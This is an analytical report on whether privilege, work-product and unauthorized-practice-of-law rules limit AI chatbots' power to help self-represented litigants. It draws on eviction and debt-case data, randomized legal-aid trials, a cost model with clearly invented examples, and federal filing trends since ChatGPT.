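# Whether legal rules favouring human lawyers reduce AI's power to equalize access to justice

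## The claim to be judged and the legal rules behind it

Access to justice means people's practical ability to use the law and the courts, whatever their income. In the United States it depends heavily on who can pay for a lawyer. Poor defendants in criminal cases have a constitutional right to a lawyer, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to extend that right to civil cases, in which one party sues another over matters such as rent, debt, custody or injury (Gundlach and Smith, 2022, *Expanding the Federal Work Product Doctrine to Unrepresented Litigants*). Many people therefore conduct their cases without a lawyer, as self-represented litigants ("pro se" in US courts). State courts receive about 20 million civil cases a year, and Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* estimates that at least one side lacks a lawyer in three quarters of them. AI chatbots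 now offer these people answers to legal questions in ordinary language at little or no cost.

Suppose a tenant in California finds an eviction notice on her door. She tells a free chatbot everything, including that she withheld a month's rent because the heating failed and then spent the money. The chatbot explains the notice, points to a possible defect in it and drafts a reply. The lawyer for her landlord, a company, uploads the lease, the payment records and some internal emails to an AI service that the law firm pays for, and asks where the notice is weak and what the tenant will probably argue. The tenant and the lawyer both get useful help within a minute or so.

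The terms differ, though. The tenant uses a consumer AI tool, a free or low-priced chatbot on standard terms. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI also lets authorized staff look at consumer chats for several purposes, including legal matters, and asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. The lawyer uses an enterprise AI tool, under a contract that restricts storage, sharing and training. OpenAI promises not to train on business customers' data by default, and it lets some of them decide how long it keeps that data.

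The law may also treat the two conversations differently. Courts have long shielded a licensed lawyer's preparation of a case from the other side, and the lawyer's questions are part of that preparation. The tenant's admission about the rent money is stored on a technology company's servers, and the landlord could try to obtain it. A federal court in New York considered a version of this issue in 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*. A well-informed neighbour who gave the tenant the same advice as the chatbot might also have broken state law.

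The claim to be judged generalizes from this pair. AI makes legal help cheap, and cheap help should matter most to people who had none. But some legal rules protect or permit only advice that passes through a human intermediary, a licensed person who is usually a lawyer, and human intermediaries cost money. So the rules may pass much of the gain to people who could already pay. That argument has three links:

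1. AI helps people without lawyers.
2. AI helps people without lawyers more than it helps people with lawyers.
3. Legal rules take away more of the gain from people without lawyers than from people with them.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Chatbots might confidently give tenants wrong information about deadlines, leaving no gain for the rules to take away. Or chatbots might help tenants but help lawyers more, because lawyers know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. AI would then widen the gap even without the rules, and repealing them might limit the widening but would not make AI an equalizer. The rules might also matter less in practice than on paper. If landlords' lawyers never ask for chat logs and no state acts against a chatbot provider, the tenant loses little.

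### How a US civil case runs

A case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, in which they describe the harm, explain how the defendant caused it and ask the court for a remedy. The plaintiff also pays a filing fee and "serves" the defendant by delivering a copy in the way the law requires. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that plaintiffs who cannot afford the fee may ask for a waiver. Researchers use these waivers as a sign of low income.

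The defendant then has to respond with an answer or a motion. An answer admits or denies what the complaint alleges and raises any defences. The Nebraska Supreme Court describes a motion as asking the court to rule against the plaintiff because some legal principle bars the suit. The usual example is the motion to dismiss, which typically argues that the plaintiff would have no case even if every fact in the complaint were true. California has its own versions of both for tenants. Most sued tenants who respond file an answer on a standard form, but Orange County Superior Court's *I Have Been Sued (Tenant)* also lists a demurrer, which challenges the notice or the complaint itself and which tenants can use only if they know about it, and a motion to quash, which argues that the landlord served the papers improperly. If the motion to quash succeeds, the landlord has to serve the papers again.

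Doing nothing is the worst response to a lawsuit, because a defendant who misses the deadline can lose by default judgment, without the court considering their side. In a California eviction, the tenant has ten court days after service to respond. If the tenant doesn't, the landlord can ask for a default judgment the next day, according to California Courts' *Ask for a default judgment*. A late answer still counts until the landlord asks, but the tenant can no longer file one once the court has entered the default, so even a few days can decide the case. In the federal courts, under Rule 55, the clerk "must" enter a default against a party who fails to respond. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) proposed replacing the word "must".

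If the case survives the opening exchange, the parties enter discovery, in which each side must give the other names of witnesses, copies of documents, and written answers to written questions. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before trial, in depositions. *Confidential Discovery* (Reagan, 2012) describes a party as presumptively entitled to all relevant information in the opponent's control, so long as the party "knows how to ask for it", which is easy for a lawyer but hard for almost anyone else.

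U.S. Courts says that the "overwhelming majority" of civil cases end before trial, through rulings or settlements. A judge may end a case by summary judgment, a ruling that no factual dispute needs a trial and that the law favours one side. Perhaps more often, the parties settle. At trial, the plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

These stages matter for the claim because the rules apply at different points. Confidentiality rules apply mainly in discovery, when one side asks to see what the other has written. Licensing rules apply much earlier, when the tenant first asks somebody what to do. A tenant who loses by default never reaches a dispute over her chat logs, so the confidentiality rules may barely affect her case while the licensing rules affect it a good deal.

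### The rules that favour a human intermediary

Attorney-client privilege lets a client, including a company, refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer and keep them out of evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the purpose is "to encourage full and frank communication between attorneys and their clients", since a lawyer who does not know the facts cannot advise well. The Practising Law Institute breaks the rule into five elements: a communication, an attorney, a client, confidentiality, and the purpose of getting legal advice. The tenant's conversation with a chatbot appears to lack an attorney.

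Work product protection covers material that a party or its representative prepares for litigation, whether or not anyone communicated it to a lawyer. An opponent can get this material by showing a substantial need for it and no other reasonable way to obtain the equivalent, but even then the court must shield the opinions and legal theories of the party's "attorney or other representative". The rule grew out of a 1947 Supreme Court case, *Hickman v. Taylor*, in which the Court worried that lawyers would stop writing things down if their opponents could demand their notes. Gundlach and Smith point out that self-represented litigants get the basic protection under the federal rule but have no clear claim to the stronger protection for their own thoughts about the case.

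Waiver is the loss of a protection, most often because its holder shared the material with someone else. The reasoning is that once the material has been shared, there is no secret left to protect. Sharing waives privilege more easily than it waives work-product protection. According to a Society of Actuaries (2008) newsletter on tax practice, disclosure waives work-product protection when it is made to an outsider with no interest in keeping the material confidential. Whether an AI company is such an outsider may depend on the contract, so the difference between consumer and enterprise tools could matter legally.

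Here, a protective order is a court order that limits what the parties may do with confidential material they receive in discovery. A court issues one for good cause, which means that disclosure would cause a specific and serious harm. The purpose is to make parties more willing to hand material over. Some orders also mark documents "attorney eyes only", so that the lawyer may read them but the client may not. Reagan gives trade secrets as the common example. Such a term is written for parties who have lawyers, and it is awkward at best for a litigant who has none.

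US states forbid the unauthorized practice of law, which means giving legal advice or representation without a licence. The official comment published by the D.C. Bar states that the ban is meant to protect the public from legal services by unqualified people, and that the definition of legal practice varies from place to place. Some definitions are very broad. Stanford Law School (2024) quotes one that covers "any service rendered involving legal knowledge or legal advice", and notes that other states ban unlicensed practice without defining it.

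Even court clerks sometimes withhold basic information because they fear these laws. Courts have become more helpful over the past few decades, and many now run self-help centres, but they have to stay neutral. A long-serving Los Angeles judge, writing in Engstrom and Engstrom's *Lessons from the Field* (2025), explains that court staff can teach people about procedure and help them fill in forms but cannot recommend a strategy or challenge the other side's version of the facts. This is limited legal help, meaning help with part of a case, and it does not extend to the tenant's most pressing question, which is what to do.

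None of these rules has the stated purpose of favouring the rich. Frank conversation with a lawyer, room to prepare a case and protection from quacks are all worth having, and poor people probably suffer most from bad advice because they are least able to recover from a mistake. But a rule with a good purpose can still have an unequal effect, and the claim concerns the effect. Whether the licensing rules achieve their purpose is also disputed. According to Stanford Law School, the US Department of Justice has argued that they harm consumers by putting basic legal services out of reach.

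### Access, results and the gap

People who say that AI "improves access to justice" may mean that more people reach court, or at least take part in cases against them; that people without lawyers get better results; or that the outcome gap shrinks. The outcome gap is the difference in results between litigants with and without lawyers in comparable cases. The first two improvements can happen while the gap widens.

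Suppose landlords sue 1,000 tenants who have no lawyer, and similar landlords sue a similar group of tenants who have lawyers. The numbers below are invented.

| | Tenants without lawyers who file an answer | Share of those who keep their home | Share of tenants with lawyers who keep their home | Outcome gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 300 | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| With AI, if the rules did not apply | 600 | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
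| With AI and the rules | 440 | 25% | 64% | 39 points |

From the top row to the bottom one, the number of tenants without lawyers who take part rises from 300 to 440. A larger share of them also succeed, so 110 keep their homes instead of 60. A charity that counted either figure would be right to report an improvement, but the gap has grown from 30 points to 39.

The claim depends on the middle row, which nobody can observe. Without the rules, AI would have added 20 points for tenants without lawyers and 15 for tenants with lawyers, narrowing the gap by 5. The rules then take 15 points from the first group and 1 from the second, widening the gap by 14. The gap therefore grows from 30 points to 39 (30 − 5 + 14). All three links hold in this example, but it is easy to invent numbers for which one of them fails. A rule could even add points, if it saves tenants from advice that would have lost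 them the case.

Real figures are harder to interpret for two reasons. First, inequality can grow in percentage points while shrinking as a ratio. If the success rate of tenants without lawyers had risen to 30 percent instead of 25, the gap would be 34 points, still wider than before AI, but tenants with lawyers would succeed at 2.1 times the rate of the others, down from 2.5 times. Second, new participants may have weaker cases. Suppose the original 300 tenants still succeed 20 percent of the time, and AI brings in another 200 who succeed 10 percent of the time. The combined rate falls to 16 percent, which looks like harm, although nobody did worse and 20 more people kept their homes.

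These figures indirectly reflect the landlord's own use of AI. AI may help the tenant write a better answer, but it may also help the landlord's lawyer write a better reply, and the success rate measures only the net effect. Tests that give AI to only one side will miss this offsetting effect.

The three links determine the order of the checks. The report first examines the size of the gap before AI, what a lawyer costs and how much difference one makes. It then uses court records since the release of ChatGPT, which can show whether more people are taking part, and trials of AI legal help for people without lawyers, which can show whether it improves what they do. It compares these results with the gains of people who have lawyers. Finally, it turns to the rules and asks who keeps confidentiality when a chat becomes evidence, whether a new privilege for AI conversations would help, and how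 far licensing laws limit the advice a chatbot may give. Places with looser licensing, such as England and Wales, provide the closest available evidence on the missing middle row.

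## Measuring what a lawyer costs and changes

About two thirds of Americans had a legal problem in the four years before a recent survey, with almost no difference by income. IAALS's *US Justice Needs Data Reveals No Americans Unaffected by Justice Crisis*, which draws on answers from more than 10,000 people, reports rates of 64 to 67 percent across household income groups. The groups differ in what they can do about their legal problems.

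### How many people go without help

The usual measure of unmet need comes from the Legal Services Corporation, a nonprofit that Congress founded in 1974 and the country's largest funder of free civil legal aid. Its *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026) reports that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92 percent of their civil legal problems. The organizations it funds turn away 49 percent of the eligible people who come to them. The income limits for eligibility are low, at $41,250 for a family of four and $19,950 for a single person in 2026. Congress gave the Corporation $540 million for fiscal 2026. The Corporation wants $2.14 billion for 2027 to serve the eligible people it now turns away, while the White House has proposed shutting it down.

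Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap* (2022), which reports the older survey behind the 92 percent figure, found that people looked for legal help with only a quarter of the problems that affected them substantially. The figure is therefore not a count of people who wanted a lawyer and could not pay. Of those who did not look, 46 percent mentioned cost, and many others did not see the point. When the Legal Services Corporation compared income groups, most people in each group either thought that a lawyer could not help with problems like theirs (44 to 47 percent) or were not sure (19 to 30 percent). A lower price would do little for someone who has never thought of asking a lawyer. A chatbot might do more, if the person describes the problem to it for some other reason and learns that the problem is a legal one.

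Free legal aid also leaves out most of the middle class. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the Struggle to Afford Lawyers Affects Middle-Income Americans* (2026) puts 52 percent of US adults in that class and concludes that they would almost certainly not get a free lawyer. In Maryland, 10 percent of households live below the federal poverty line, and another 28 percent live above it but earn too little to cover food, housing and childcare. The Maryland Access to Justice Commission's *Affordable Law Task Force* (2023) describes people of modest means as earning too much for legal aid and too little for a lawyer at market rates. The claim about AI therefore concerns a much larger group than the poor.

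### Who sues whom

Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026) shows which side lacks a lawyer, which the estimate that three quarters of state civil cases have a side without one does not. It covers cases that people and companies filed between July 2025 and June 2026 outside Denver County Court. The state's county courts deal mainly with debt collection, but they also hear evictions, restraining orders and name changes.

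| Type of case in Colorado | People and companies filing, share without a lawyer | People and companies responding, share without a lawyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| County civil (mostly debt, also eviction) | 17% | 96% |
| District civil | 16% | 61% |
| Divorce and other family cases | 76% | 74% |

In the typical county case, a creditor or landlord with a lawyer faces someone without one. In family cases both sides usually lack a lawyer, so a tool that helped everyone equally would favour neither. The figures show cases as they stood in late July 2026, and some defendants in recent cases may have hired a lawyer since. The 96 percent presumably includes many people who never responded to the lawsuit, and so did not argue their own cases.

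Landlords elsewhere are also far more likely than tenants to have a lawyer in eviction cases. *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) reports that 91 percent of landlords and 5 percent of tenants have one in Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis. The gap remains even in Washington State, where tenants have a legal right to a free lawyer. PRB's *Legal Aid for Evicted Tenants Shows Health Benefits* reports that 97 percent of landlords there had lawyers, compared with only 45 percent of evicted tenants. Nearly 40 percent of the cases from early 2024 ended in default judgments.

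In the dozen states and territories that report the case category that includes most debt collection, filings in that category rose from about 86,000 in 2022 to more than 234,000 in 2025, according to preliminary data in the National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025*. The people AI would have to help are therefore mostly defendants, and their number is growing each year.

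### What a lawyer costs

Around 2010 the law professor Gillian Hadfield said that "you can hardly find a lawyer who charges less than $150 per hour" (Wall Street Journal, quoted in ABA Journal's *Middle-Class Dilemma*). Rates have risen since. The calculations below assume $300 an hour.

The cost of a lawyer depends as much on the hours worked as on the hourly rate. In one of the Massachusetts eviction trials described below, legal aid lawyers who took on a whole case spent about 12.4 hours on it. That would cost $1,860 at $150 an hour and $3,720 at $300. A private lawyer with a paying client might well spend less time, but even six hours at $300 would cost $1,800.

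These are large sums next to the amounts in dispute. In the Memphis trial by Caspi and Rafkin, tenants who were not offered a lawyer owed their landlords an average of $2,311 under court judgments. Rents in that group were about $900 to $1,000 a month, and applicants' incomes averaged about $1,400 a month. A tenant who paid $1,800 to fight a claim for $2,311 would need an excellent chance of winning to come out ahead, and would also have to find the $1,800. A landlord or debt collector with hundreds of similar cases does better, because one lawyer can reuse the same documents.

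Some lawyers work for much less. The Memphis programme paid outside lawyers $250 to $350 a case. Caspi and Rafkin call this the market price in their paper. But in *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), an episode of Proof Over Precedent, the podcast of Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab, Caspi later described it as a discount for work that was close to volunteering, and said that some law firms never collected their money. Rafkin added that lawyers usually cost far more. At Hadfield's old minimum of $150 an hour, $350 buys a little over two hours.

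*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) puts the federal filing fee at $405, about twice the median fee in state courts. For most people with a small claim, the filing fee is small compared with the cost of a lawyer.

### Why raw comparisons mislead

People without lawyers lose far more often. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* reports that self-represented plaintiffs in federal courts lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017. Lawyers might not have won many of those cases either. They choose their clients, and a lawyer who is paid only out of the winnings has good reason to refuse a weak case. People with more money are more likely to hire lawyers, and they may also keep better records and find it easier to take a day off for a hearing.

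Lawyers' selection of cases can by itself produce a large gap in win rates. Suppose 1,000 people have claims, and lawyers have no effect on who wins. Half the claims are strong and win 60 percent of the time, and half are weak and win 10 percent of the time. Lawyers take 400 of the strong claims and 50 of the weak ones. Their clients win 54 percent of their cases, and everybody else wins 19 percent. A researcher who compared the two groups might credit lawyers with the whole 35-point gap.

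The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because legal aid groups may deliberately take the most desperate cases, which makes their lawyers look less useful than they are. Adjusting for the type of case and the client's income helps, but court files rarely record how strong a claim was.

A randomized trial avoids the problem by using chance to decide who is offered help. Legal aid groups have to turn people away anyway, so a lottery is a fairly defensible way to choose. But some people decline the offer, and some in the control group find a lawyer elsewhere, so the effect of an offer is usually smaller than the effect of having a lawyer. Researchers estimate the effect of having a lawyer by dividing the effect of the offer by the difference between the two groups in the share of people who had a lawyer. If an offer raises that share by 60 percentage points and lowers the eviction rate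 by 24 points, having a lawyer lowers it by an estimated 40 points (24 ÷ 0.6).

### What the trials found

*Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) studied offers of representation from the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where law students represent clients under supervision, to people in Massachusetts with appeals over unemployment benefits. Of 207 claimants, 78 got an offer and 129 did not. The offer had no detectable effect on winning, as 76 percent of claimants with an offer succeeded, compared with 72 percent of those without one. It delayed decisions by about two weeks. Many people in the control group found representation elsewhere, which weakened the comparison. The judges in these hearings also question witnesses themselves, which may leave an advocate less to add.

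The same two researchers then ran two randomized trials in eviction cases with Jonathan Hennessy, in two courts on the outskirts of Boston. Everyone got limited legal help, and chance decided who was also offered a lawyer for the whole case, so neither trial compared having a lawyer with having no help.

One trial took place in a district court, which hears many kinds of case. The researchers assigned 74 tenants and other occupants to be offered full representation by a lawyer and 55 to receive limited assistance, including a clinic on the eviction process and help with forms. About two thirds of the first group kept their homes, compared with about one third of the second. In the smaller number of cases where money was at stake, the first group also did better by an average of more than seven months' rent.

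The other trial, mostly of cases in a specialized housing court, found no such difference. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, compared 85 people who got the full offer with 99 who got limited help. The limited help was more generous here: a clinic of one to two hours, help with answer and discovery forms, and a "lawyer for the day" who negotiated in the hallway and in mediation but did not file motions or speak in court. People with the full offer got an average of 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time, compared with 1.7 for the others. Yet the two groups had nearly the same results on keeping the home, on money and on almost everything else the researchers measured. A trial this small will often miss a difference of less than about 20 percentage points, so it rules out a very large benefit but not a modest one.

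With two courts and many differences between them, the trials cannot show why the extra hours mattered so much in one and so little in the other. One possible reason is that lawyers had little to do in the housing court. Only seven of the 137 cases that reached litigation had a hearing with evidence, a judge made a contested ruling about once in every four cases, and nearly all cases ended in an agreement. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, points out that a housing specialist led the mediation forcefully and that the judge pressed the parties to settle. The lawyer-for-the-day programme may have been unusually good, so that 1.7 hours provided most of the benefit. The two legal aid groups also differed in how they found clients and how aggressively they litigated.

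A much older pair of randomized trials suggests that a court's own habits may affect how much a lawyer helps. In 1972 Stapleton and Teitelbaum reported the results of offering lawyers at random to young people in two juvenile courts. In one court the share whom judges found delinquent fell from 56 to 40 percent, and in the other it did not change. The researchers attributed the difference to informal procedures in the second court, where judges could discourage lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights.

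The Memphis trial had more participants than its predecessors and came closer to comparing a lawyer with no help at all. According to *Right to Counsel A Memphis Pilot Program Report* (2025), 2,631 people applied and the programme took on 337. Its lawyers could negotiate, raise defences, file motions and go to trial. Caspi and Rafkin compared 307 tenants who were offered a lawyer through a lottery with 833 who were not and who received only a little information about their rights. In the control group, 61 percent had an eviction judgment against them within 180 days. Having a lawyer reduced that share by 22.5 percentage points and cut the amount tenants owed by about half.

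Those averages combine two very different periods. Until the end of 2022, a local emergency programme paid off tenants' overdue rent, typically around $4,000. While it lasted, 63 percent of tenants without the offer had a judgment against them after 180 days, compared with 20 percent of those who had a lawyer. After the money ran out, lawyers still delayed judgments, mostly by asking for postponements. But by 180 days the estimated reduction was only 8 points, with a margin of error that ranged from a reduction of about 21 points to a small increase.

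The rental programme did not end at random, so the comparison over time is weaker evidence than the lottery, but other findings support the comparison. Lawyers raised a tenant's chance of getting the rent money by about 24 percentage points, and their effect on judgments fell by roughly two thirds once the researchers accounted for who received it. In the podcast, Caspi and Rafkin said the availability of such money may explain a little over half of the variation between eviction trials.

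Caspi and Rafkin tested on a small scale whether counsellors could help tenants by filling in a form, without a lawyer, and found that this was not enough. The lawyers' postponements gave the money time to arrive, and their assurances convinced landlords that it was coming. Greiner, who hosts the podcast, asked whether any of this requires three years of law school. Caspi agreed that it might not, and suggested that limited help with requesting a postponement could be more efficient.

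To help a client, a lawyer seems to need something to work with, such as a valid defence, a fund that pays arrears or a judge who will listen, and the same must be true of a chatbot. Tennessee law gives a tenant who owes rent few defences, and even a clear, cheap explanation of that law will not create more. In the Massachusetts district court, by contrast, good help made a large difference, but forms and a clinic did not provide that help.

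Trials also don't measure what happens when everybody gets help. *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* (Collinson, Humphries and colleagues, 2024) found that advertised rents in New York City rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years of the city introducing free lawyers for tenants. If AI made every tenant better at resisting eviction, landlords might also raise rents, and tenants who never go to court would pay more too.

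### Hiring, acting alone or giving up

Shah and Levy offer a simple model of how people decide what to do with a legal problem. They adapted it from work by the economist Gary Becker on when households buy a service and when they produce it themselves. A person with a possible claim has three options, and picks the one with the highest value:

- Hire a lawyer: the expected result with a lawyer, minus the lawyer's price.
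- Act alone: the expected result without a lawyer, minus the cost of the effort.
- Give up: zero.

Effort here includes time, trouble and worry. More of it improves the result, but each extra hour helps less and costs more, so the person stops where another hour is no longer worth it. Write *L* for the expected result with a lawyer, *S* for the result alone, *c* for the cost of effort and *p* for the lawyer's price. Hiring beats acting alone when *L* − *p* is at least *S* − *c*, or in other words when

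*p* ≤ (*L* − *S*) + *c*

The right-hand side is what a lawyer is worth to this person: the improvement in the result plus the effort saved. Call it *V*.

The Memphis trial suggests that the second part can be the larger one. After the rental money ran out, Caspi and Rafkin offered applicants a real choice between a lawyer and cash. On average, tenants wanted $691 to give up the lawyer, and 42 percent preferred the lawyer to $1,000. The benefit the researchers could calculate, from the effect of fewer evictions on later wages, was only about $75. When asked what they valued, 63 percent of tenants mentioned less stress and 39 percent mentioned fighting the eviction in court. A tenant who would turn down a sum of money to keep a lawyer may still be unable to pay that sum for one, and the model leaves out this difference unless the price includes the hardship of paying.

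In the model, AI makes it easier for people to do their own legal work. It lowers *c*, because drafting takes less time, and raises *S*, because the draft is better. Together, these changes reduce *V* by an amount that Shah and Levy call *a*. People for whom a lawyer was only just worth the price, with *V* between *p* and *p* + *a*, now act alone. So do some people who used to give up, because *S* − *c* has risen above zero for them. Only this second group represents new access to the courts. In the federal records that Shah and Levy examined, cases with lawyers did not decline as self-represented cases grew. They add that AI may help people learn that they have a claim, which the model counts as part of a better result.

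The model fits plaintiffs better than defendants because a plaintiff who gives up loses nothing further. For defendants, zero has to represent the default judgment, and other outcomes have to be measured as improvements on it. The model also leaves out AI's effect on lawyers. Shah and Levy argue that lawyers would gain less from the same technology because they already produce adequate documents. That is plausible for drafting, but it assumes much of what must be shown to support the claim's second link.

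The model has no place for legal rules, so two terms are added here that are not in Shah and Levy's paper. Let *r* be the cost of a rule that burdens only the AI route, and *h* the harm to the user that the rule prevents. If *S* and *c* now stand for the result and the effort with AI, the value of acting alone with AI becomes

*S* − *c* − *r* + *h*

For a confidentiality rule, *r* is the chance that the other side obtains the chat multiplied by the damage it would do. A 5 percent chance of losing $2,000 makes *r* $100. For a licensing rule, *r* is the value of the advice that a chatbot withholds or a company never offers. The harm prevented, *h*, is mostly the cost of bad advice.

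*h* can be above zero only if people would otherwise trust bad advice too much, or if the rule pushes companies to give better advice. Someone who knows exactly how reliable a chatbot is can ignore it, so they gain nothing from a rule that takes it away. People who know little about the law probably find it hard to spot a wrong answer, so the first condition is easy to meet in principle. Evidence is needed to show how large *h* is in practice. Harm to others, such as opponents who face baseless lawsuits, needs separate treatment.

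### One debt case, three defendants

In this example, all the inputs are invented. A debt collector sues for $4,000. A defendant who ignores the lawsuit will owe all of it, and every figure below is an improvement on that outcome.

A defendant with a lawyer has a 60 percent chance of defeating the claim, which is worth $2,400. The lawyer charges $1,800 for six hours at $300 an hour. The wealthy defendant can pay this without difficulty. The middle-income defendant has to borrow and cut other spending, which brings the real cost to $2,500. For the poor defendant, $1,800 is more than a month's income, and raising it would mean falling behind on rent, so the real cost is $3,300.

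A defendant who acts alone without AI has a 20 percent chance of success, worth $800. The effort costs the poor defendant $900 in lost shifts and worry, the middle-income defendant $700, and the wealthy defendant, whose time is expensive, $1,500. With AI, the chance rises to 30 percent, worth $1,200, and the cost of the effort falls to $700 for the poor defendant, $500 for the middle-income defendant and $1,000 for the wealthy one. A rule then costs each AI user $500 and prevents $100 of harm.

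| Net value of each option | Poor | Middle-income | Wealthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give up | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Hire a lawyer | −$900 | −$100 | $600 |
| Act alone without AI | −$100 | $100 | −$700 |
| Act alone with AI, no rule | $500 | $700 | $200 |
| Act alone with AI, with the rule | $100 | $300 | −$200 |

Before AI, the poor defendant gives up, the middle-income defendant acts alone and the wealthy defendant hires a lawyer. Without the rule, AI leads the poor defendant to respond to the lawsuit and makes both the poor and middle-income defendants better off, while the wealthy defendant keeps the lawyer. The difference between the wealthy and the poor defendant falls from $600 to $100. With both AI and the rule, the difference is $500.

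The same rule applies to everybody, but it costs the wealthy defendant nothing, because they would have hired a lawyer anyway. A rule can cost a person at most what they would gain by using AI instead of their next-best option. If the net burden were $600 instead of $400, the poor defendant would give up again and lose the whole $500 gain.

The result depends on *h* as much as on *r*. If chatbots often gave disastrous advice that defendants believed, and the rule prevented $700 of harm instead of $100, acting alone with AI would be worth $700 to the poor defendant, $200 more than without the rule, and the rule would narrow the gap. The gap in dollars also differs from the gap in outcomes. Even without the rule, the poor defendant has a 30 percent chance of defeating the claim and the wealthy one has 60 percent, although they end up only $100 apart after subtracting the lawyer's fee and the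 value of the effort.

Suppose AI also cuts the lawyer's work from six hours to four, and the lawyer passes on the whole saving, so the fee falls to $1,200 while the extra costs of raising the money stay the same. Hiring a lawyer is then worth $1,200 to the wealthy defendant, $500 to the middle-income one and −$300 to the poor one. Without the rule, the poor and middle-income defendants still prefer to act alone with AI, and the wealthy defendant is $700 ahead of the poor one, slightly more than before AI existed. With the rule, the middle-income defendant switches to the lawyer, and the wealthy defendant's lead over the poor one grows to $1,100.

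## Reading the court records since ChatGPT

If AI has made it easier to act without a lawyer, more people should be doing so, and the federal courts keep good records of who does. In the three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of federal civil cases that people bring without a lawyer roughly doubled, but the people bringing them were about as likely to get a good result as before.

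### The rise in self-represented plaintiffs

Shah and Levy counted about 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal 2005 onward (a federal fiscal year ends on September 30). They left out prisoners' cases, which follow different rules, and mass litigation, where one faulty product can lead to many thousands of similar complaints. The share of cases with a self-represented party stayed near 11 percent for almost two decades and then rose.

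| Fiscal year | Cases with a self-represented party | Share of all cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2005–2022 (yearly average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The rise seems to have continued. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives a count of 29,323 for 2026 as of May. That is ahead of the 2025 pace if the count covers the fiscal year that began in October.

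Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. Self-represented plaintiffs brought an average of 19,705 cases a year between fiscal 2015 and 2022, and 39,167 in fiscal 2025. Over the same period, cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896.

The growth also varies by type of case. Shah and Levy ranked 86 types by how often people had gone without a lawyer before AI, and divided them into "simple" cases, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and "complex" ones, such as patents, product liability and insurance. The self-represented share rose steeply in simple cases but barely changed in complex ones. Shah and Levy take this as a sign of AI's influence, because drafting the complaint is much of the work in a simple case, whereas a patent case also needs expert witnesses and long discovery.

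The contrast is partly arithmetic. If the number of cases without lawyers grows by half everywhere and the number with lawyers stays the same, a share of 30 percent becomes about 39 percent, but a share of 4 percent becomes only about 6. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) compared the share of plaintiffs without lawyers in fiscal 2025 with its average for 2010 to 2022. The share rose from 26.1 to 38.5 percent in civil rights cases and from 4.2 to 6.7 percent in contract cases, a proportionally larger increase. Intellectual property cases do fit Shah and Levy's account, with a rise from only 2.9 to 3.4 percent.

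In Social Security appeals, the share fell from 6.4 to 4.0 percent. The law caps representatives' fees in these appeals, and representatives handle most of the claims. People may have less reason to use a chatbot where they can already get an affordable human representative.

Multiplying Zhang and colleagues' rates by their case counts gives about 17,000 more cases from self-represented plaintiffs in fiscal 2025 than in an average year before AI. Civil rights suits account for about 10,000 of them.

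Vermont provides the most direct evidence that AI led people to file. Self-represented cases in its federal court rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the increase came from immigrants asking a judge to order the immigration agency to decide their delayed applications. According to Shah and Levy, these applicants shared instructions online for drafting the papers with AI and filing them in Vermont, a small court with a reputation for speed. One widely read guide advised having Microsoft's Copilot write a draft and then paying a lawyer on the freelance site Fiverr $150 to review it. But Vermont is too small to explain the national rise, since leaving it out lowers the national share of self-represented cases by half a percentage point at most.

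Court records do not show how many of the new plaintiffs would otherwise have given up and how many would have hired a lawyer. But Zhang and colleagues found that inflation-adjusted household spending on legal services in 2025 was 12 percent above its pre-pandemic trend, so people do not seem to have abandoned lawyers in large numbers.

### AI-written text in complaints

Shah and Levy also looked for AI-written text in the complaints themselves. They drew 200 at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. With 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could be anywhere from about 13 to 24 percent because of sampling error.

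The complaints came from a public archive to which lawyers, journalists and researchers upload court documents. The 18 percent figure covers complaints by both lawyers and self-represented litigants, but the archive underrepresents people without lawyers. If they use AI more than lawyers do, the share across all federal complaints is probably higher.

The best-known criticism of the paper is Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, which Jason Tashea published in June 2026 as a fellow there. It wrongly describes the sample as 1,600 filings by self-represented litigants and places it at the centre of the paper. The sample is mixed, and the main evidence is the count of 4.5 million cases, which does not depend on a detector.

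Tashea also argues that AI detectors are unreliable. Researchers had not tested Pangram on legal writing, other detectors have wrongly flagged people who write in a second language, and paraphrasing can hide AI text. Pangram flagged only one of the legal complaints from before ChatGPT, which removes much of the worry about false alarms. That result is less reassuring about self-represented litigants, who are scarce in the archive and may write in a second language more often than lawyers do. If paraphrasing hid some AI text from Pangram, the true share would be higher than 18 percent.

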